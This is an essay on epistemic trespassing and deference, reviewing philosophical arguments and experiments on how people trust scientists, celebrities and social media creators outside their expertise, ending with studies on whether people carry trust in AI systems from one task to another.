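Those advantages don't seem to protect philosophers from some simple errors. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order shouldn't matter, but it swayed the philosophers' judgments about as much as the non-philosophers'. This counts against trusting philosophers' quick reactions, but it doesn't show that they give bad moral advice, since they may do better when they have months to think about a question.

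The philosopher Michael Cholbi has pointed out that even if moral experts exist, the people who need them may be unable to find them. Someone who doesn't know whether to move her father into a nursing home can't check an adviser's past answers to such questions unless she already knows which answers were right. She will see some of the consequences of her decision, but she can't tell from them whether she owed her father more.

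Experts can help with parts of her question. A doctor can estimate how quickly her father's illness will progress, an accountant can work out what she can afford, and a mathematician might notice that two of her principles contradict each other. The hard part is deciding how much her father's wishes should count against her own life, and there is no good evidence that skill in medicine, accounting or mathematics makes anyone better at that.

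Some philosophers, including Alison Hills, also doubt that a person should defer on moral questions, even to a reliable adviser. Someone who defers would know what to do without understanding why it was right. If that understanding matters, the adviser should mainly help her see the reasons, and his record then matters less because she can think them through herself.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

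Philosophers also disagree about what a listener should do with her own reasons once she has found an authority. In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's judgment should replace them. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of a certain kind of diagnosis right and a patient would get 60% right. A patient who always accepts the doctor's diagnosis will be right 90% of the time. If she overrules the doctor whenever her own reasons seem strong, she will probably do worse, because she is bad at telling when the doctor is wrong.

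Grundmann similarly argues that a layperson who recognizes that an expert has more evidence and reasons better about it has grounds to think her own reasons would only lead her away from the right answer. He notes that Jennifer Lackey disagrees. She regards experts as advisers, whose judgments are strong evidence that a listener adds to what she already knows.

Trespassing causes more trouble for the view that an expert's word should replace a listener's other evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman is 20% sure that vitamin C slows cancer, because of what her doctor has told her. Then she hears that Pauling says it does. She thinks he is four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, but because he is outside his field, the right figure is only one and a half. If she adds his word to her other evidence, she becomes 50% sure, when she should be about 27% sure.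 If she replaces her other evidence with his word, starting from even odds, she becomes 80% sure. She overestimates the value of his word equally in both cases, but in the second she also discards the evidence that would have limited her error.

Zagzebski could reply that Pauling was never an authority on cancer. On her view, a listener should defer only if she has good reason to think that deferring will get her to the truth more reliably than working it out herself. That reply is fair when the listener notices that the speaker has left his field, but she may not notice if an engineer on television moves from a collapsed bridge to tariffs in the same calm voice. A viewer who runs an import business knows something about tariffs. That knowledge can make her wonder whether the engineer understands them if she is weighing his remark as evidence, but not if his judgment has already replaced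 her own reasons. *Expert authority and its assessment* describes a related tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something because the authority said it.

Listeners who weigh their own reasons alongside an expert's opinion can misuse those reasons. A man who is sure that vaccines are dangerous may treat his certainty as evidence against what an immunologist tells him, and hardly change his mind. He would be better off replacing his reasons with hers, provided she really is an immunologist.

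## How people judge scientists who speak outside their specialty

Laypeople usually trust an expert less when her training is unrelated to the topic she is discussing. But they often care even more about whether she agrees with them, and they seem to doubt the speaker more readily than her claims. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with invented speakers, none of whom had a great reputation in another field, as Linus Pauling did.

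### How much people care about an expert's field

In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) first asked 208 Americans what they would look for in an expert on subjects such as nutrition, the stock market and abortion. Participants gave the highest ratings to qualities like personal experience, intelligence and moral character, followed by a relevant degree, years of education and recognition from other experts. They did not think the expert's politics mattered very much.

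In the second study, 498 people read short biographies of invented experts on the same subjects. The researchers randomly varied seven details of each biography, so an expert might have the right degree but little experience. They measured trust by averaging four ratings, such as how much the reader would trust the expert's opinion. A degree in a relevant subject raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations, long experience of researching the subject by 0.54, and recognition from other scientists by 0.41. A degree from an Ivy League university raised it by only 0.11, and a large social media following by 0.09.

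People in the first study gave personal experience some of the highest ratings, but in the second study, which had different participants, it raised trust by only 0.16 on average. It mattered much more for some topics than for others. For a stock expert, having made millions raised trust about as much as having studied finance instead of classics. That effect seems too large, since a fortune made in the stock market can owe a lot to luck.

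News reports often quote scientists whose fields are harder to tell apart than classics and stock picking. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people read 16 short made-up news articles with real headlines from *Nature* and *Science*. In every article, one scientist made a claim about his or her own subject, and a second scientist of the same rank called the findings debatable. The second scientist's field was relevant to the claim in half of the articles and unrelated to it in the others. In one article, for example, the dissenter was an evolutionary ecologist for some participants and a microbiologist for others.

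Participants trusted the first scientist more when the dissenter came from an unrelated field. Among 105 Australian psychology students, average trust in the first scientist was 6.54 out of 10 when the dissenter's field was unrelated and 5.83 when it was relevant, a difference of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). The difference was smaller among 110 people of 22 nationalities (d = 0.26) and 105 Australians (d = 0.27) recruited online.

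In all three groups, only the more scientifically literate participants took the dissenter's field into account when deciding how much to trust the first scientist. The first two experiments measured literacy with a short quiz on facts, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and the third used a test of scientific reasoning. The result makes sense because a reader has to know roughly what microbiologists study to tell when one has left the field. It also means that the people who most need protection from trespassers may be the least likely to notice them.

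Every article in the experiments contained a dissenter, so there was no baseline for measuring how much harm the irrelevant dissenters did. A microbiologist's objection may have lowered trust in the ecologist a little, or readers may have ignored it completely. Van Antwerpen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even questionable dissenters can sway readers.

Participants made less use of another clue Goldman recommends, whether a speaker has something to gain. Some of the dissenters worked for a company the finding would hurt, or had a rival theory to defend. The students trusted the first scientist slightly more in those cases (d = 0.15), but the other two groups did not.

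### Fields that seem close enough

DiPaolo predicted that listeners would find a trespass harder to spot when the two fields are close. Güngör and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own results. Most people can see that a mechanical engineer shouldn't give medical advice, but they might decide that a chemist like Pauling is "close enough".

A Swiss experiment gives this some support. In *The future might be female*, Bundi, Hanimann and colleagues (2024) showed 1,854 people a newspaper quotation in which a professor said that each extra half a degree of warming makes heat waves, heavy rainfall and droughts more frequent and intense, and that climate change also worsens problems such as poverty and terrorism. Some participants read that the speaker was a professor of environmental physics, and others read that the speaker was a professor of sociology. The two professors' average credibility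 ratings differed by less than 0.02 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The quotation is partly about physics and partly about society, so each professor was probably outside their field for some of it. Readers may not have noticed, or they may have thought that expertise in one part was enough. They may also have assumed that each professor was passing on what colleagues had found, which would not be trespassing. The experiment is therefore a weak test. A better one would have the sociologist make a claim only about rainfall.

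These experiments also don't show how much fame adds to people's trust in a scientist. A researcher could test this by attributing the same claim about a drug to a Nobel-winning chemist, an unknown chemist, a pharmacologist and someone with no scientific training. The difference in trust between the two chemists would show how much a prize in one field adds to a scientist's credibility in another. The same question applies to a celebrity who recommends a medicine. It would be reasonable to trust the Nobel winner somewhat more than the unknown chemist, but not as much as the pharmacologist. Experiments that only compare relevant with irrelevant training can show that people trust scientists from the wrong field less, but not whether they lower their trust enough.

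### Doubting the speaker more than the claim

In their third experiment, van Antwerpen and colleagues also asked participants to rate how trustworthy the dissenters were. Dissenters from unrelated fields averaged 3.39 out of 10 and those from relevant fields 5.52, a large effect (d = 0.93). The dissenter's field had much less effect on how much participants believed the original claim. Average belief was 6.83 out of 10 when the field was unrelated and 6.37 when it was relevant (d = 0.24).

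Some of this gap is expected, because belief in a claim also depends on how plausible it is and who first made it. For every article, the researchers also asked whether the dissenter had the right expertise to comment, which may have drawn attention to the dissenter's field. Newspaper readers aren't asked this, so they may discount trespassers less.

Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Germany in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*. They gave people a text making the sweeping claim that nature-based measures alone were enough to prevent natural disasters. Some readers learned that the author had a long academic career in the subject. Others learned that the author had no academic background and had become interested after a flood in his or her home town.

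In the first study, with 203 people recruited mainly through a university, readers rated the academic's expertise at 5.97 out of 7 and the newcomer's at 3.51. The gap was smaller for the text's credibility, which they rated at 4.85 when it was attributed to the academic and 4.47 when it was attributed to the newcomer. In the second study, with 182 people from a wider range of backgrounds, readers again rated the academic's expertise far higher, but they did not rate the text as significantly more credible when it was attributed to the academic.

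Ulsperger and colleagues suspected that the newcomer's experience of flooding had confused the comparison, so they separated the two kinds of expertise in a third study with 206 people. An academic career made the text more credible, but first-hand experience of a major flood and of flood prevention did not. This fits the small effect of personal experience that Güngör and colleagues found, though readers might value experience more on a subject like mental illness.

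The studies didn't test trespassing directly, because each text's author had either relevant academic expertise or none. But if readers barely mark down a text when its author has no academic background, they may mark it down even less when the author is a professor in another field. This would help explain how a trespasser's idea can persist after people have learned to distrust the trespasser.

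### Agreement as a rival to credentials

The experts in Güngör and colleagues' first two studies expressed no opinions. In the third study, 1,776 people read about an invented researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The better-qualified version had a degree in medicine, had studied the subject since graduating and had already written two books. The less-qualified version had a degree in mechanical engineering, had worked for a consulting company for ten years and had started researching abortion only three years before the best-seller came out. The biography said the researcher was pro-choice, said the researcher was pro-life, or gave no view.

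Participants trusted the better-qualified researcher more, but they cared more about whether the researcher agreed with them. The researcher's views had an effect size of 0.195 and qualifications one of 0.075. These figures are roughly the shares of the variation in trust that each accounted for, so views mattered more than twice as much. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, make the trade-off easier to see:

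| Researcher | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Engineer who shared the participant's view | 5.05 |
| Medical graduate whose view was unknown | 4.92 |
| Medical graduate who held the opposite view | 4.01 |
| Engineer whose view was unknown | 3.98 |

An engineer could therefore make up for his lack of qualifications by agreeing with his readers, while a medical graduate who disagreed with them could lose the benefit of hers. Pro-choice and pro-life participants were about equally biased, and people with firmer convictions about abortion were more biased. Yet participants in the first study had not thought an expert's politics very important.

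Partisan participants distinguished between the two researchers' qualifications about as well whether or not they shared the researcher's views, and however strongly they felt about abortion. But the engineer had less experience as well as the wrong degree, so the third study can't show how much trust he lost because of his field alone. He had also spent three years on the subject, so some people might not consider him a trespasser.

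Part of the preference for agreement may be reasonable. If a woman is confident that abortion is wrong, her beliefs give her some reason to think a researcher who agrees with her has better judgment than one who doesn't. Abortion is also partly a moral question, and a medical degree may not help much more with that part than an engineering degree. So it isn't clear that the medical graduate deserved to win by a wide margin.

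Participants also tended to think that a researcher who agreed with them had spent longer studying abortion and had a more relevant academic background than one who disagreed, even though the biographies gave the same facts about both. The effects were small, but a researcher's opinion about abortion has no bearing on how relevant a background in mechanical engineering is to it.

Güngör and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, the tendency of a good impression in one respect to raise judgments in others. They had already seen a similar effect in the second study, where readers judged experts with a relevant degree to have attended more prestigious universities and to be better known to the public, regardless of what their biographies said. Some inferences of this kind are sensible. A reader who knows only that a scientist has won many awards can reasonably guess that the public has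 heard of him, but she has much less reason to guess when his biography already says how well known he is.

The halo effect could help a trespasser in two ways. Listeners who admire a chemist's prize may assume he has also studied the medical question carefully, and listeners who like his conclusion may decide that chemistry is close enough to medicine. The experiments provide direct evidence only for the second way.

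### Politics and shapes

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) tested whether political agreement affects how people judge a skill that has nothing to do with politics. Americans sorted colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". In between, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After each answer, they saw how one of four other supposed participants had responded. For the shapes, they also learned who had been right.

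The four others were in fact simple algorithms, but the participants took them for people, so this isn't evidence about trust in AI. Two of them agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on 20%. In each pair, one sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other got half right, no better than guessing. Participants rated how competent each was at sorting shapes, then sorted more shapes themselves and could choose whose answer to see before settling on their own. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had reason to consult whoever was best at the task.

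| Source | Competence rating (first experiment, second experiment) | How often participants chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% |
| Like-minded and guessing | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% |
| Not like-minded but accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% |
| Not like-minded and guessing | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% |

In both experiments, participants thought the like-minded guesser was better at sorting shapes than the accurate source who disagreed with them about politics. They also consulted the guesser more often in the first experiment, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When either source contradicted them about a shape in the first experiment, participants changed their minds about equally often (57% and 58% of the time).

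This is better evidence for a halo than the abortion study, because views about the voting age have no bearing on sorting shapes. But the sources differed more in political agreement than in accuracy. The like-minded sources agreed with the participant four times as often as the others, whereas the accurate sources were right only 1.6 times as often as the guessers. Participants saw each source sort only 20 shapes before they rated it, so the accurate ones would have got about 16 right and the guessers about 10. With a longer record and a bigger difference in accuracy, people might have cared less about politics.

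How Marks and colleagues selected participants may also have exaggerated the effect. To reach the second stage, people had to identify which sources were more similar to them in at least 11 out of 12 comparisons. More than a third failed this test in the first experiment, and nearly half in the second. There was no similar test of whether they had noticed who was good at shapes. The results therefore describe people who had paid close attention to the others' opinions and may be more easily influenced by them.

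### When scientists post about politics

A scientist who discusses politics in public usually has listeners on both sides. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg analyzed the Twitter posts of nearly 98,000 American academics from 2016 to 2022. They found that 44% of the academics had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate policy, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with only 7% of other American users.

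The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose posts showed different political leanings. Participants rated neutral academics the most credible on average. They rated moderate Democrats 7% less credible than neutral academics, moderate Republicans 9% less, strong Democrats 11% less, and strong Republicans 39% less. They were also less willing to read opinion pieces by partisan academics. The main results held up in a second sample of 2,000 people.

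Partisan scientists gained little extra trust from supporters to offset the distrust of opponents. Democrats rated Democratic scientists about the same as neutral ones and rated Republican scientists lower. Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists to neutral ones but had less confidence in the most strongly Republican ones.

In the abortion study, by contrast, researchers gained about as much trust from people who agreed with them as they lost from people who didn't. The engineer's rating rose by 1.07 points when he agreed with the participant, and the medical graduate's fell by 0.91 when she disagreed. One possible reason for the contrast is that a book on abortion presents evidence on a single question, while a partisan post may look like party loyalty. In either case, a trespasser who cares only about pleasing one side may lose little by speaking out.

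The political penalty applies even to scientists who speak within their own field, so it isn't a penalty for trespassing. In a further experiment, Alabrese and colleagues used only economists, and Republicans found them less credible when they shared economic research whose message Republicans disliked. In the main experiment, a scientist's field made no significant difference to credibility.

The 128 scientists surveyed by Alabrese and colleagues made a different distinction, considering it more acceptable to express opinions within their expertise than outside it. They expected speaking within their expertise to help their reputations slightly and speaking outside it to hurt them mildly. They also expected a larger penalty for political posts than the experiment had found. Many hesitated to share political views at all, so the fear of losing credibility may silence both people who know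 the subject and people who don't.

### The authority of science in general

A trespasser also benefits from being a scientist of any kind. *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 10,195 people in 24 countries read obscure, meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. Participants found the scientist more credible in every country and at every level of religiosity, although religious people showed a weaker preference. The paper also reports a similar pattern in separate surveys of trust in 143 countries.

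People may give gurus undeserved credit as well. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes the "guru effect", a term associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, in which followers find deep meaning in a guru's incomprehensible remarks and admire him more for them. The paper also reports that religious participants tended to find significance in the nonsense regardless of who had supposedly written it, while atheists showed the strongest preference for the scientist.

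The Einstein effect is easy to overstate. Trusting scientists more than gurus is sensible on most factual questions, and comparing the two can't show how much a scientist's name adds to an unsigned statement. A meaningless statement also belongs to no field in which a scientist could be an expert or a trespasser. But participants seem to have given the scientist credit for being a scientist before they could have judged whether the statement made sense.

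The appearance of technical skill can have the same effect. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to judge the quality of the research. He added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts. Washington Monthly reports that the equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences, but not those with degrees in mathematics and the sciences.

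All of these readers were well educated, but a general education wasn't enough for them to recognize nonsense in a subject they hadn't studied. A physicist who publishes equations about sociology may therefore impress sociologists. Eriksson's evidence is limited to one experiment with two abstracts and one kind of nonsense.

Authority may even affect judgments that need no outside knowledge. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* describes an experiment in which people accepted the conclusions of short logical arguments more often when they were attributed to a Harvard psychologist than to a mechanic, although the source has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it is a problem for Goldman's advice that novices look at the experts' arguments, because a speaker's reputation could change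 how good the arguments seem.

### Real experts in false stories

People who spread false claims also use the authority of experts. In *Identifying fake experts*, van Eck, Hameleers and van der Goot examined 33 statements about climate change and COVID-19 that Dutch and Belgian fact-checkers had rejected. All of them referred to experts or scientific evidence. One quoted a psychologist who called the pandemic response a "hoax" and argued that vaccination should never have been allowed. Van Eck and colleagues classify this as trespassing.

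Most of the experts had real expertise in relevant fields and were not trespassing. The false stories had quoted them selectively or out of context, or used something true they had said to support a false conclusion. For example, a Belgian official responsible for the COVID-19 response had talked on television about the difficulties of compulsory vaccination, and a false story used his words as proof that he wanted it. Another story cited a genuine research article to support the claim that respirators had killed almost all COVID-19 patients, which the article did not show.

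The researchers chose only false statements that mentioned experts or evidence, and they did not count each type, so the study can't show how much misinformation relies on trespassers. But it does show a limit to teaching people to ask whether an expert has the right training. A reader who asked only that would have caught the psychologist but missed the misquoted official, because catching the misquote also required checking what the official had actually said.

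## How far celebrities are believed on subjects they do not know

A celebrity can influence people on a subject he knows nothing about, even when nobody mistakes him for an expert. A famous actor who recommends a vaccine already has the attention of millions. Many of them like him, and after years of watching him they may feel they know him, a one-sided attachment that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. His fans may also expect other people to follow his advice and take that as a reason to follow it themselves, much as diners choose a crowded restaurant over an empty one.

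*Following celebrities' medical advice* (Hoffman and Tan, 2013) collects explanations from several disciplines for why people follow such advice. When doctors, friends and websites disagree, a celebrity's endorsement can make one option stand out. People may copy a star to gain some of her glamour or status. Fans may feel uncomfortable ignoring someone they admire, and so persuade themselves that her advice is good. Few of these explanations require people to think that the celebrity knows much about medicine. One that does is the halo effect, which Hoffman and Tan use to argue that people see celebrities as more credible than doctors. But their review mainly lists possible mechanisms and does not measure how strong each one is.

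### Noticing, believing and acting

Suppose a singer tells her followers that childhood vaccines are safe. One follower may believe her and take his daughter to be vaccinated. Another may share the message without giving it much thought, or believe it but never make an appointment. A third may have believed in vaccines for years and only needed a reminder. *Celebrities’ impact on health-related knowledge, attitudes, behaviors, and status outcomes*, a plan for a review of the research, separates what people know from what they think, what they do and how healthy they are.

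A celebrity's message can change someone's mind without that person deferring to the celebrity, because the message might contain a good argument or a fact the person didn't know. To detect deference, researchers need to show people the same message with and without the celebrity's name and see whether the name affects what they believe.

### A vaccination campaign in Indonesia

Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, came close to testing this with an experiment on Twitter in 2015 and 2016. They recruited 37 Indonesian celebrities, including musicians, actors and television personalities, along with nine organizations and about 1,000 ordinary users, mostly students. All of them let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their accounts. The researchers chose the messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

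At the time, a retweet showed the names of the person who wrote the message and the last person to pass it on, but not the names of anyone in between. If a singer wrote a message and a fan retweeted it, the fan's followers saw the singer's name. If a student wrote it and the singer retweeted it before the fan did, the fan's followers saw only the student's name and the fan's. The researchers could therefore compare people who knew a celebrity was involved with people who did not, even though both groups received similar messages by similar routes.

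Messages got 72% more likes and retweets when the celebrity's name was visible. But fans had chosen what to retweet, and those who passed on the singer's own messages may have had different followers from those who passed on the student's. The researchers therefore had some participants' accounts retweet randomly chosen messages. The effect was at least as large, but this sample was small and the result could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Celebrities' direct followers, who knew the celebrity was involved either way, liked or retweeted a message about three times as often when the celebrity had written it as when the celebrity had only passed it on.

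So the celebrities reached a large audience, and their names also made people more willing to respond. But a fan can retweet a singer's message about polio just because she likes the singer.

The researchers also randomly added a source to some messages, such as the Ministry of Health's Twitter handle. Adding a source reduced retweets by 27%. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share messages partly to show that they can recognize good information, and that sharing a message shows this less when an authority has already vouched for it. An official source may also make a message sound less like the celebrity's own words. Neither explanation implies that people believed the sourced messages less, and the experiment did not test whether they did. Still, the result gives celebrities who want a large audience a reason not to mention the experts they rely on.

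The researchers randomly chose which celebrities would post first. After about half had posted, they interviewed 2,441 Twitter users by phone about their beliefs and behavior. By then, some users had by chance seen more of the messages than others. The table shows the estimated effect of seeing about 15 more messages.

| Outcome | Average | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the campaign's hashtag | 8% | +21% |
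| Had heard about immunization on Twitter | 18% | +9% |
| Knew that the vaccines were made in Indonesia | 58% | +4% |
| Reported a recent vaccination among neighbors' children | 36% | +13% |
| Reported a recent vaccination among friends' children | 35% | +16% |
| Had recently vaccinated their own child | | none detected |

These effects are smaller than they may look, since a 21% increase on 8% is less than two percentage points. Only the result for friends' children was statistically significant at the 5% level, and only by one of the study's two methods. That result may also reflect people talking more about vaccination rather than more children being vaccinated. The question about where vaccines were made mattered because vaccines were rumored to contain pig products, which would make them unacceptable to Muslims. People who saw more messages did no better on three other questions, including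 whether herbal supplements could replace vaccines. The study was too small to rule out a substantial effect on parents' own decisions.

The phone survey compared people who had seen more messages with people who had seen fewer, so it can't show whether they would have learned as much from messages by unknown students. The evidence that a celebrity's name makes a difference is therefore much stronger for sharing than for belief.

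### Oprah Winfrey and the 2008 primary

In May 2007 the American talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination, the first time she had endorsed a candidate. Garthwaite and Moore (2012) estimated in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* that her endorsement brought him about a million votes, more than his margin over Hillary Clinton in the states they studied.

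Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated how many fans Oprah Winfrey had in each county from her magazine's circulation in 2005, before she had any public connection with Obama. In states that held primaries, Obama's vote share was about 0.34 percentage points higher where circulation was 10% higher, after they adjusted for differences in race, income, education and other factors. They found similar results using sales of her book club picks.

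There is some evidence against the possibility that people who read Winfrey's magazine would have liked Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore found no significant link between the magazine's circulation and votes for Democrats in earlier Senate elections. The circulation of *Self* and *People*, which had similar readers, did not predict higher support for Obama in the primary states. Donations to his campaign also rose more after the endorsement in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well.

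Another check is less convincing because it might have missed a real link. They found no significant link between circulation and Obama's vote in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, but they found none there in 2008 either. Winfrey's readers could also have liked something about Obama in particular that would not have shown up in earlier elections. Winfrey probably won him many votes, but the figure of a million is much less certain.

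It is hard to know why Winfrey's fans voted for Obama. She may have made them notice a newcomer, or they may have trusted her judgment. Northwestern University quoted the economist Craig Garthwaite in 2024 as saying that the choice in 2008 was less about policy than about who the candidates were. Winfrey had interviewed people for a living for more than 20 years. That experience might make it reasonable to give some weight to her opinion of a candidate's character, but it would be a poor reason to trust her on monetary policy.

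Winfrey is also an extreme case. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, its sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the previous 12 weeks to 643,000 in the next 12. Garthwaite and Moore studied her partly because they thought that if any celebrity could measurably affect an election, she could. By contrast, according to KQED, a 2010 report from North Carolina State University found that endorsements by the actors George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help political candidates.

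Voters may be poor judges of how much celebrity endorsements influence them. In a poll that Garthwaite and Moore cite, 69% of people said Winfrey's endorsement would not affect their own vote, but 60% thought it would help Obama.

### Fit between the celebrity and the subject

Advertising experiments test an endorser's effect more directly, by showing people the same product with different endorsers or with none. Across 46 such experiments with 10,357 participants, published up to April 2016, the average effect of a celebrity was close to zero (d = 0.04). People liked a product somewhat more with a celebrity than with no endorser (d = 0.24), but less than with a quality seal or an award (d = −0.44). These results don't fit well with the idea that people generally find celebrities more credible than better-informed sources.

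Effects vary widely around the average, partly depending on how well the celebrity suits the product. For example, an attractive model suits cosmetics, but an athlete does not suit a guitar. A good fit moderately improved people's opinions of the product and their intentions to buy or use it. Celebrities were also more effective when they simply appeared with a product than when they openly recommended it. A statistical model based on these experiments predicts that a male actor who suits an unfamiliar product and simply appears with it would improve opinions by 0.90 standard deviations. A female actor who doesn't suit it and openly recommends it would worsen them by 0.58.

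Celebrities are less persuasive when they don't suit a product, much as people trust scientists less when their training is unrelated to the topic. But a celebrity can suit a product without knowing much about it. A tennis champion who advertises rackets can probably recognize a good one, but a model with clear skin may suit a face cream without knowing what is in it, and an actor who plays a surgeon may seem to suit a medicine although he has never treated a patient. The experiments also found that male celebrities were more persuasive than female ones, which has nothing to do with what they knew about the products. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, so it is unclear how many would have bought anything.

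### Social media creators

Much of today's celebrity influence comes from people who became famous by posting their own videos. A Pew survey found that more than a third of Americans under 30 regularly get news from such creators.

For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 presidential election. They randomly encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators for about five months. Some of these participants got creators who mostly discussed politics, while others got creators who mostly posted about other things and occasionally covered subjects like climate change. Another group followed creators with almost no political content, and a final group received no recommendations. The main results come from participants who were paid up to $20 every two weeks for answering quiz questions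 about the creators' videos.

Around the election, people following either kind of left-leaning creator held views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than people following the nonpolitical creators, partly because the nonpolitical group had become more conservative. In January, those following left-leaning creators also directed about ten percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes. But Chmel and colleagues found no effect on whether people voted, protested or took part in politics in other ways.

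Participants found the mostly apolitical creators more informative and trustworthy than the political ones. The two groups had similar effects overall, but the apolitical creators posted much less about politics, so each of their political videos probably had a larger effect. A cook may therefore change more minds with one video about climate policy than a political commentator would, perhaps because her followers already trust her.

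However, the creators differed in what they said as well as in their usual subjects. The mostly apolitical ones had made nonpartisan educational videos as part of a fellowship, while the political ones often made partisan comments. Participants who trusted their creators most were persuaded most, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign trust, and people may trust a creator because they already find her views appealing. Having a cook and a commentator read the same script would be a better test of deference.

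### Celebrities who speak as patients

A celebrity with a disease knows something about it that her doctor may not, such as what it is like to wait for a test result or live with a drug's side effects. But she can't learn from her own illness how accurate the test is or who else should take it, because those questions require evidence from many patients and her case may be unusual.

Angelina Jolie had both breasts removed after testing positive for a mutation in the BRCA1 gene that greatly increases the risk of breast cancer. She had good reason to consider surgery, but the mutation is rare, and doctors recommend the test only for women with a high risk or a family history of the disease. Hoffman and Tan think her announcement may have led many other women to seek the test. Christina Applegate, an actor who had breast cancer at 36, promoted magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for early detection.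 The US National Cancer Institute does not endorse MRI for women at average risk, and it costs about ten times as much as a mammogram.

The British television presenter Michael Parkinson generalized wrongly from his own prostate cancer when he told men that they didn't have the disease if they could urinate against a wall from two feet away. Early prostate cancer often causes no trouble with urination, so a man who passed this test might wrongly decide not to see a doctor.

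Celebrity patients can greatly increase the number of people who get screened for cancer. Hoffman and Tan report that mammogram bookings rose 40% in four Australian states after the singer Kylie Minogue's breast cancer diagnosis. The reality-television star Jade Goody died of cervical cancer in March 2009, and twice as many women in England had cervical screening that month as in March 2008. In the month after the journalist Katie Couric had a colonoscopy on television in 2000, a group of 400 American doctors carried out 21% more bowel cancer screenings.

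These figures don't come from randomized experiments, but such sudden changes were probably due at least partly to the publicity. The changes are still weak evidence of deference. The news of Goody's death could remind women to book a test they already believed in, even if she had never given medical advice. Couric's viewers could see for themselves what a colonoscopy involved. In the experiments by Güngör and Ulsperger and their colleagues, personal experience did little to make unknown speakers or their claims more credible, so famous patients' influence may come more from their fame than from what their illness taught them.

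### How a celebrity differs from a trespassing scientist

Some celebrities are trespassers in Ballantyne's sense, such as a great cellist who gives advice about cancer, though a reality-television star may not be an expert in any field. But few people would think that playing the cello well is evidence of knowing about cancer. Pauling's readers could more easily think this about chemistry, and they would have been partly right, since a chemist probably knows more medicine than the average person. Pauling's qualifications would also have impressed most people who checked them, while a cellist's would clearly show no medical training.

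DiPaolo's complaint that trespassers abuse expert authority therefore applies less well to celebrities. But followers can be vulnerable even if they don't think a celebrity is an expert. The actor Suzanne Somers promoted an enzyme treatment for pancreatic cancer. When researchers compared it with chemotherapy, patients who had chemotherapy lived significantly longer and had a better quality of life. A patient who chose the enzymes because she felt she knew Somers could have lost months of life, even if she didn't think Somers was a cancer specialist.

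A celebrity doesn't need to understand medicine to pass on good advice. The Indonesian celebrities relayed messages the Ministry of Health had approved, much as Watson's family doctor relays what vaccine researchers agree on. Hoffman and Tan want health authorities to work with celebrities in this way, and suggest requiring celebrities to disclose payments. But a celebrity who can't judge medical claims has to choose her sources as any other novice would. The Indonesian experiment used only approved messages, so it can't show whether the celebrities' followers would be less willing to share a false one.

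## Whether people carry trust in AI from one kind of task to another

AI systems now have an impressive record in mathematics and coding. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a research-level mathematics test run by Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't measure the code's quality.

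Someone who has heard that an AI system is good at geometry may ask it whether she should leave her husband. Researchers can test whether a system's record on one task makes people trust it more on another by showing them how it did on the first, then asking how well they expect it to do on the second or seeing whether they follow its advice there. Most experiments so far have used tasks much more alike than solving geometry problems and giving marriage advice.

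### Early studies of how people generalize

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied people's trust in a robot that did household tasks and in a simulated self-driving car that drove and parked. Its models allowed trust earned on one task to carry over more to some tasks than to others, and they predicted people's trust in new tasks better than the prevailing models did. People's trust in a machine therefore seems to depend on the task.

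Other evidence suggests that people distinguish too little between an AI's abilities. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate how well the AI would do compared with themselves.

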